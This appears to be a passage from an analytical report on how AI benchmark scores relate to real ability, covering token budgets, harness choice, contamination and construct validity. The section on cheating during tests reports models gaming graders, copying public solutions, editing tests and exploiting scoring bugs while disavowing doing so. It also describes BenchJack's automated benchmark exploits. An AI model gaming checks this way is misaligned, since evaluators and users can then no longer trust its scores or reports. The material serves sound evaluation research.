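tokens ∝ (human time)<sup>b</sup>,

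with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. By this formula, an hour-long task needs between 18 and 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. AISI's own rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Taken at face value, those round numbers rise faster than the formula allows, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

The data include only tasks that some agent completed. They omit long tasks that every agent abandoned for lack of tokens, so the true relationship may be steeper. AISI also reports wide variation around the trend and has tested it only on software and hacking. Even so, the trend explains why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, one of the hacking benchmarks, simulates a network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

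A tight budget barely lowers an older model's score, because the model would fail the long tasks anyway. It lowers the score of a newer model that could otherwise complete them. McFadyen and colleagues tested this explanation by separating three kinds of improvement: how many tasks a model can solve in at least two runs, how consistently it solves them, and how few tokens it needs. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and on three of them the improvement was significantly concentrated on the harder tasks. Newer models were also more consistent on five of the six. They used significantly fewer tokens on only four, so their lower token use does not make up for a tight budget.

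The cap also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI estimated the time horizon of models on its hacking tasks. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget, so the horizon doubled in about five-eighths of the time.

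Progress was less even on individual tasks. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark. The FrontierMath results warrant particular caution because the newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training.

C(m) depends on what an actor can afford, so it rises as tokens get cheaper even if the model stays the same. For actors with little money, a low budget can still be the right one to test. AISI solves this by publishing the whole curve, so readers can look up the budget relevant to them. This is expensive for the longest tasks. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

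### What a model remembers: the case of ARC-AGI-3

In AISI's experiment, the harness let models keep a summary of their work. A harness that discards more can lower a score dramatically, as happened in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released that March. It consists of simple two-dimensional games with no stated rules or goal. On each turn, the model receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and it has to work out what the game is by playing.

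The score compares how many actions a model takes on each level with how many people took when they first played. A model scores 100 per cent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize keeps separate from its public ones. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private set.

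OpenAI's engineers found this puzzling, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that after every action, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the working it writes out before it acts. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so the model lost its early observations too.

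The engineers kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text as before. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

Other developers raised the same model's score by changing how it approached the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema, which has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything it has seen so far and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games. When the model scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game at a higher reasoning setting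 and kept the better result. Keeping the better result favours lucky runs, as choosing the best of 20 prompts does, but luck alone could hardly explain a rise from 13 per cent to 95 per cent.

Written notes can serve as a memory too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built around Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a freely available Chinese model, and run for nine hours on a single graphics processor. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and the system scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design and training choices, so the score does not show how much the notes contributed.

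### Two scores for one model

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness, the same for every company's models, carried forward only the notes the model saved. The second, a "provider adapter", preserved the model's reasoning between requests and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the adapter, at about $19,000.

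With the standard harness, Astra's score rose sharply with the amount of reasoning it did before each move, from 38.6 per cent at the medium setting to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to "none". The extra reasoning on each turn had probably been making up for what the standard harness discarded.

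The gap persisted in later models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the following scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

ARC Prize argues that its standard harness, a plain interface common to all models, makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between models fairer. If each company brings its own software, a higher score may reflect better engineering around the model. Constantin notes that after the launch, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the 99.9 per cent and described the benchmark as saturated. Even ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78 for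 GPT-5.6 and 99.95 for GPT-6 in one column with no mention of the harness.

When both models use the standard harness, the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is 55 points, not 92. The nearest comparison in which both have memory gives about 62 points, from 38.3 to 99.9, though Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's from the semi-private ones. Both comparisons show a very large improvement in the model. They also count against Constantin's headline, because much the same two settings had left Sol at 38.3 per cent. The adapter gave Astra continued access to its own reasoning but no information about the games.

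OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that its customers use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, and its products retain it, so a test that discards it measures the model under conditions that few users would choose. Any developer who pays for access can turn the settings on. This argument is convincing if the question is what Astra can do, because the adapter is an affordable protocol and the successes are genuine. The 62.7 per cent score is a weaker lower bound on Astra's ability than the 99.9 per cent score.

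OpenAI's argument is less useful for deciding which of two models is better. A shared harness, like a shared prompt, can suit one model more than another. Switching from the standard harness to an adapter raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48. The two models are about 20 points apart with the standard harness and less than 3 apart with adapters. But a model's score with an adapter depends on the quality of its company's software as well as the model, and when scores are near 100 per cent, they leave little room to tell models apart.

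The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100 to 97.72 on ARC Prize's results page, which gives one score per model. The first comparison is more useful to a developer who wants to put different models into one existing harness, if that harness resembles ARC Prize's. A buyer who plans to use each company's own software would learn more from the second. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of score on its leaderboard and to label the harness used for each.

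## When a score overstates what the model can do

A model can get an answer marked correct by guessing it, remembering it from training, looking it up during the test or fooling the program that marks it. If this happens often enough, the score exceeds the ability it is supposed to measure, so it is not even a lower bound on that ability. A better harness can raise a score without making it misleading, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, as long as the model still does the tasks.

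### Guessing

A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose it knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks blindly among n options on the rest. Its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/n, which rearranges to

k = (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

With four options per question, a score of 40 per cent corrected for guessing is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20 per cent. On a 100-question test, this means the model could solve 20 questions and got another 20 right by chance. The correction shrinks as scores rise, so a score of 90 per cent falls only to about 87 per cent.

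The formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that can always rule out two wrong options but has to guess between the other two will score 50 per cent. The formula credits it with knowing a third of the answers, although it was never sure of any. Whether partial knowledge is useful depends on the job. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that always guessing raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting clinical decisions.

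Blind guessing inflates scores much less when the answer is a long hidden string. CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, searched its logs from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises whose answers are such strings. All 14 models had tried to guess a string at least once, and none had succeeded.

### Answers from the training data

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and can solve half of the other 80. It scores 20 + 40 = 60 per cent, but its ability on tasks it has not seen is 50 per cent. More generally, if it has memorised a share c of the tasks and can solve a share a of the rest,

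a = (s − c) / (1 − c).

A score of 60 per cent is consistent with an ability of 60 per cent if the model has memorised none of the tasks, 50 per cent if it has memorised a fifth of them, or 20 per cent if it has memorised half. Evaluators know the score but rarely know what share of the tasks the model has memorised, because most developers do not publish their training data.

Developers can search that data for test questions and delete them, but simple searches miss a lot. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take planted shortcuts, cites earlier findings that text matching misses paraphrased questions and that test material can enter through other datasets built from a benchmark. More careful developers also check for similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items by searching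 for exact matches and near-duplicates and by comparing what the tasks ask for.

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard test of programming ability and shows how hard it is to avoid contamination. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the patch works. The original repairs are public, and many developers train their models on the same projects.

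OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to draw out what a model had memorized. All three models reproduced some original repairs or problem descriptions in detail. Gemini 3 Flash gave an exact repair, including line numbers, from only the task's identification number. OpenAI does not report what share of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, and a model that can reproduce a repair when prompted might have solved the task without having memorized it. But OpenAI also found evidence that models succeeded more often on tasks they had seen.

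Part of that evidence came from faulty tasks. OpenAI had software engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Most of the faulty tests rejected correct work, for example by requiring a function name that the bug report never mentioned. Such faults lower the score of a model that works only from the report. A model that passes anyway either guessed correctly or had information that the report left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the report did not ask for but that was introduced in a later release of the software.

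If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent by the time of the audit, so further gains would have been weak evidence of better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

It has since withdrawn that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review, supervised by researchers, found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Some have tests that check too little, so incomplete repairs pass and inflate scores. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, and the automated review in 4.1 per cent. By either count, nearly a quarter of all tasks had other faults,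 mostly ones that cause correct work to fail. The best score on the benchmark had still risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, so the leading model must have passed some of those tasks as well.

### Practising for the test

A model can also gain from training on tasks that resemble the test, without ever seeing a test question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but object that it confounds comparisons, because a model that outscores another may be more capable or may just have had more practice. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks they are broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

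Researchers examined 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those trained after November 2023 led the older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared because the older models improved a great deal, some from the level of random guessing, while the newer ones gained little.

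This result alone could mean that newer models had memorised test questions and the extra training let older models catch up. To separate practice from memory, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the tests. The usual method for two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, doesn't show the model a list of options. Instead, the testing software calculates the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and takes the most probable. Newer models had no significant lead on these benchmarks under that method, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the questions as lettered multiple choice. When the researchers removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead on it disappeared. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably better only at taking multiple-choice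 tests.

A newer model's MMLU score is still a lower bound on how well it answers multiple-choice questions. But it is a mistake to treat its lead over older models as proof of greater knowledge, because the older models may have contained as much knowledge even though their answers didn't reflect it. In that case, much of the error comes from the older models' scores being too low.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them, instead of trying to ban practice. Doing this moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one model moved by 21.

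*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied the same remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. It used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks' rankings agree. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Equal practice raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed on 88 per cent of model pairs on average, up from 76 per cent.

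Equal practice may teach an ability as well as reveal it, so the adjusted score describes what a model could become rather than the model people use. Evaluators also need suitable training material and permission to retrain the model. Zhang and colleagues could therefore include only fairly small models released for anyone to modify. Nobody outside the companies can retrain most leading models this way, and these have probably had more practice than any in the study. Kapoor and colleagues note that any task defined precisely enough for a benchmark can also be trained on, and that some of the software for running agent benchmarks is also used to train agents.

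### Cheating during the test

During a test, agents can find answers that were not in their training data. CAISI calls this solution contamination, and distinguishes it from grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the marking program without doing the intended task. CAISI's logs contain both. GPT-5 found published solutions to Cybench exercises online three times, and o3 did so once. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular software flaw, but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding. This satisfied the marking program, which checked only whether the server was down.

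How much this inflates scores varies widely. In CAISI's logs for 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests but clearly did not repair the software, which added one point to its score. CAISI found no such cases for four other models, although o3 had passed two tasks by reading later versions of the code. IQuest-Coder-V1's developers reported a much more inflated score, 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official repairs from the project's change history, which the benchmark had left accessible. Without those answers, the score supports a bound of only about 61 per cent.

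Wang and colleagues also measured how high a score could go through cheating alone. They built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to look for weaknesses in a benchmark and write a program that exploits them. The program had to go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test. BenchJack found ways to cheat on all ten agent benchmarks they tried, and on nine it got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. SWE-bench, for instance, runs its tests in the same environment as the submitted code and accepts the results as reported, so nine lines of added code could make every test report a pass.

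When an auditor has built an exploit for a benchmark, a score alone cannot rule out cheating, though the exploit is no evidence that any published score came from cheating. Designers can fix many of the weaknesses. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent, and on two of them BenchJack eventually found no exploits.

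Attempts to cheat are more common than successes. For example, CAISI saw models edit the SWE-bench tests, but this had no effect because the harness restores the tests before marking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models exploited bugs in its scoring code even though, when asked, they disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew users would not want them. Newer models still try to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried shortcuts or prohibited actions on hacking tasks.

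### Work that passes the tests and fails review

A model can complete a task without cheating, pass every automatic test and still produce work that an expert would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. ("PR" stands for pull request, a proposal to add a patch to a project.) METR hired four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 tasks, without knowing whether a human or a model had written each one.

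Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with a 34 per cent approval rate would get an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. Before this adjustment, approval rates were on average 35 percentage points below the scores from the automatic tests. After it, the average gap was still 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the projects.

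What the score overstates depends on why the maintainers rejected the patches. Some were poor contributions because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, but they may still have fixed the bug. Others broke something else or did not fix the reported problem, so the test score was too high even as a measure of bug fixing.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise a patch after review, and better prompts might have removed many of the faults. The approval rate is therefore a lower bound on the models' ability to write acceptable patches, which is more demanding than passing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the gap may be different for later models. The gap may also depend on the size of the task. The human patches in this sample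 changed about 17 lines on average. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes earlier work on a few larger tasks, where an agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review.

METR's results are compatible with OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified often rejects correct work, because the same benchmark can fail good patches on its hardest tasks and pass bad ones elsewhere. OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that a strong model kept failing. When METR's maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found a wrongly rejected one for only 1 of 27 tasks, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 16 per cent. Wrong passes and wrong failures do not reliably cancel out, because their sizes differ from model to model.

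### The best of many entries

A leaderboard can exaggerate a model's ability if its developer chooses which results to show, even when the work is honest and the marking is accurate. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a model on a 500-task benchmark and publishes only the best score. Each version has a true success rate of 60 per cent, and their scores differ only by luck. The published score will be about 63 per cent on average. If a rival enters an equally good model once, the company has a 10 in 11 chance of ranking above it.

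Developers who choose among versions of a model by test score also gradually fit the model to the test, even if no test question enters the training data. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated use of the same held-back questions as a separate way for information about a test to reach a model. Readers could correct for this selection if developers stated how many versions they had tried, but a leaderboard that lists only the best version omits that number. Developers also choose which benchmark results to announce, and may leave poor ones out of the launch material.

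Cheating can affect leaderboards too. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models from the company Poolside, says that models could cheat on all four agent benchmarks Poolside used, through leaked change histories or web searches, and that public leaderboard results showed signs of this. Poolside removed the change histories from its own copies and offered the fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. It also searched its own runs for cheating and found no significant amount.

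### Checking the successes

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only once someone has checked the model's successes, but reviewers need not check every one. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and reviewers pick 20 of the 60 successes at random and find all 20 genuine. If seven or more of the 60 were false, a sample of 20 would miss all of them less than 5 per cent of the time. The reviewers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that at least 54 are genuine, assuming they would recognise a false one. Sampling is much less useful for detecting whether a model ever cheats. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating and recommends using AI tools to search all the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did.

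Such tools make mistakes. CAISI had people confirm every successful case its tool reported, but says the tool may have missed others. UK AISI reviews transcripts manually before it publishes a capability result, and says it knows of no successful cheating in its published results. It warns that more capable models may find unforeseen ways to cheat or do more to hide their cheating. Transcripts also reveal problems that lower scores. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study of 6,390 transcripts, reports refusals and faulty tools, either of which can make a model fail a task it could do.

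Experts can catch bad work that automatic tests accept, but they are expensive and often disagree. OpenAI needed at least five engineers for each task in its two audits, and METR's maintainers disagreed about patches that their own projects had already accepted.

Expert review and transcripts do not reliably reveal memorised answers, because a memorised repair can look just like one the model worked out. The best protection is to use new tasks that the evaluators keep private. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write for a test, because the solutions to these tasks have never been online. If a model does much worse on such tasks than on a public benchmark, contamination is one explanation, but the new tasks may also be harder. Evaluators can also change a detail in a public task so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. Private tasks do not stay private forever, because evaluators have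 to send them to the developer's computers to test a model that runs only there.

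## Whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

If a benchmark's tasks are new and private, and reviewers have confirmed that every success is genuine, the score supports a lower bound on how well the model does those tasks. But designers usually name a benchmark after something broader, such as reasoning or general knowledge. A model that solves 60 of 100 logic puzzles may still be unable to follow a legal argument. Whether the puzzles are evidence about reasoning at all is a question of construct validity.

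### From psychological tests to benchmarks

A construct is a property that researchers cannot observe directly, such as anxiety, intelligence or mathematical reasoning. They infer it from things they can observe, usually answers to questions. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. Some tests are easy to check. For example, psychologists can compare scores on a test for selecting pilots with the trainees' later results. They have no comparable results for checking an anxiety test, and the committee introduced the term "construct validity" for such cases.

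The classic explanation of construct validity comes from Cronbach and Meehl (1955). *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* proposes defining a construct, such as anxiety, by its place in a "nomological network", a web of lawlike relations to other constructs and to observable things. A theory of anxiety might predict that anxious people sleep badly and that anxiety falls after an exam. If scores on an anxiety questionnaire follow these predictions, both the questionnaire and the theory gain support. If they do not, either could be wrong.

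Later writers asked whether the conclusions people draw from a test are valid, rather than whether the test itself is. Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity concerns every interpretation of a score and the ethical consequences of using it. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks researchers to write out each step from the answers to the conclusion and check the assumptions behind it. On this view, the same set of school mathematics problems may support the claim that a model can do a child's homework but not the claim that it reasons logically.

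Denny Borsboom and colleagues published a stricter account in 2004, which requires that the construct exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), Freiesleben thinks this asks too much for language models, because researchers have traced only narrow behaviours, such as addition, to mechanisms inside them. Freiesleben also finds that Messick and Kane offer little help in working out what "reasoning" means, and recommends that designers draw up a nomological network before they write any questions. The approaches are compatible, because a designer needs the network to decide what to test and a buyer or regulator needs Kane's chain of steps to decide what to do with the result.

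### The evidence a benchmark needs

Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks cover the ability, in sensible proportions. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI models, point out that MMLU, the general-knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. Nothing in the idea of general knowledge justifies counting law nearly six times as much as chemistry, and this weighting can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model gets 80 per cent of the chemistry questions and 50 per cent of the law questions right, while another gets 50 and 60 per cent. Over all 2,066 questions, the second model leads by about 59 per cent to 54. If the two subjects counted equally, the first would lead by 65 to 55.

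Criterion validity is the degree to which scores track an outcome that people care about and can measure. Freiesleben's example is a firm that chooses a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. The firm should check that models with higher reasoning scores fill in more forms correctly.

Comparing benchmarks with each other provides two further kinds of evidence. A benchmark has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they are less closely related to scores on tests of different abilities. The table below gives invented correlations between four benchmarks across a large group of models. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

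| | Word problems | Competition maths | Contract law | Case law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 1 | | | |
| Competition maths | 0.72 | 1 | | |
| Contract law | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1 | |
| Case law | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 1 |

The two mathematics benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.72 and the two law benchmarks at 0.63, which is convergent evidence. The four pairs that combine a mathematics benchmark with a law benchmark correlate at only 0.22 to 0.32, which is discriminant evidence. If all six correlations were about 0.7, the designers would have no grounds for saying that the mathematics benchmarks measure mathematics rather than a general skill at benchmarks. These correlations describe differences between models, so they give no information about an ability that every model in the group has to the same degree.

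### What 445 benchmark papers reported

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the makers of language-model benchmarks provide such evidence. The review started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522, and 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert recorded how the benchmark's makers had defined the ability, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

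Most papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8 per cent of these definitions were contested. Harmlessness, for example, has many possible definitions. Only about 41 per cent of all the papers therefore gave a widely agreed definition.

Tasks were often chosen for convenience. In 12.3 per cent of cases they came only from data that were easy to get, and in another 27.0 per cent they came partly from such data. Fewer than 10 per cent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Convenient data can distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark built from AIME problems is therefore a poor test of how a model handles awkward numbers.

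Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and 53.4 per cent offered evidence of construct validity.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the ability and its parts;
- keep unrelated demands out of the test;
- sample the tasks so that they represent the ability;
- explain the limits of any reused data;
- prepare for contamination;
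- compare models with proper statistics;
- analyse the errors;
- argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity.

Tests often require skills unrelated to the ability they name. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data, and a model may know the answer but get the format wrong. Designers can test formatting separately or allow retries, then analyze the remaining errors to see whether the change worked. If most wrong answers to a reasoning test come from faulty reasoning, that supports the test's validity, but if most come from misplaced brackets, the designers should change the test.

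Bean and colleagues apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose makers said the difficulty came from reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The problems also require arithmetic, so Bean and colleagues suggest letting models submit an expression, such as 12 × 7 − 5, for the marking program to calculate. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want a clearer argument before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning.

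The review's percentages are approximate. When two experts independently coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also measures what papers report, so a benchmark with a poor write-up may still measure the ability it names.

### Inferring abilities from a table of scores

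Convergent and discriminant validity lend themselves to calculation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, begins with the latent factor model, which psychologists use to infer abilities from test scores:

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one AI model's scores on p benchmarks, and f is the list of its k underlying abilities, or factors, with k smaller than p. L is a table of loadings, each of which is how much a benchmark score rises when one ability rises by one unit. The last term, e, is the part of each score that comes from peculiarities of that benchmark, such as confusing instructions or a faulty answer key.

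The invented table above fits a model with two factors, mathematics and law, that correlate at 0.4. If all quantities are in standard deviations, the loadings on mathematics are 0.9 for word problems and 0.8 for competition maths, and the loadings on law are 0.9 for contract law and 0.7 for case law. The correlation between two benchmarks on the same factor is the product of their loadings, so the two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For benchmarks on different factors, the product also includes the correlation between the factors, which gives 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.32 for word problems and contract law. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in scores that the factor explains, so mathematics explains 81 per cent of the variation on word problems and law explains 49 per cent on case law.

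Researchers have only the scores, so they use software to search for the loadings that best account for them. In an exploratory analysis like Kearns's, the researcher then looks at which benchmarks load on each factor and decides what to call it.

Kearns applied this method to 4,395 freely available models from a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025, using their scores on 19 multiple-choice tasks. The tasks included detecting sarcasm, judging logical arguments and keeping track of shuffled objects. Scores on every pair of tasks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.64. One factor explained 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, and model size accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in those factor scores. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size rather than an ability.

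Size can hide the pattern that validity requires. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.85, a mathematics and a law benchmark correlate at 0.70, and each benchmark correlates at 0.8 with model size. The correlation that remains among models of equal size is

(r − 0.8²) / (1 − 0.8²),

where r is the original correlation. This gives 0.58 for the two mathematics benchmarks and 0.17 for the mixed pair. The difference between mathematics and law was barely visible in the original figures, but is clear once size is held constant.

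Kearns's alternative, the "structured capabilities model", makes each ability depend partly on size. It also assumes that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, since they level off near the guessing rate and near 100 per cent. With both changes, three main factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation. Tasks such as counting objects loaded most on the first, sarcasm and causal judgement on the second, and problems with many steps on the third.

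The results support the S-shaped curve better than they support the treatment of size. A version with the curve but without size produced almost the same three factors, so the curve alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. Adding size improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity, but made the overall fit slightly worse. The new model's advantage in predicting scores on a task left out of the analysis was not statistically significant. When Kearns held size constant, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something besides size also links the scores. It could be a general ability, or it could be practice with multiple-choice questions, which would raise all 19 scores together. Sühr and colleagues add that many models on such leaderboards are variants of a few originals, so the 4,395 models provide much less evidence than 4,395 independently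 developed models would.

### What a higher score means

Even a plain average rests on assumptions about ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state these assumptions as an explicit theory of capability. Someone who reports the percentage of correct answers is implicitly using classical test theory, which treats a score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε:

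φ = θ + ε.

The errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with ability, and every question counts equally. Item response theory, which many standardised exams use, instead gives each question its own difficulty b and a number a for how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(aθ − b)</sup>).

Under this theory, two models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates. Suppose a test has four questions, where a is 2 for the first two and 1 for the others. One model answers only the first two correctly, and another only the last two. Both score 50 per cent, but the first gets a higher ability estimate because its correct answers carry twice the weight.

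Some theories divide ability into skills. Suppose a set of geometry problems involves algebra and spatial reasoning. A model with the necessary skills still answers incorrectly 10 per cent of the time, and a model without them guesses correctly 20 per cent of the time. A model that solves 20 per cent of the problems evidently lacks the necessary skills. It may lack only one skill if each problem requires both, but it must lack both if either is enough. What the score implies about the model's algebra therefore depends on the evaluator's theory of which skills the problems require.

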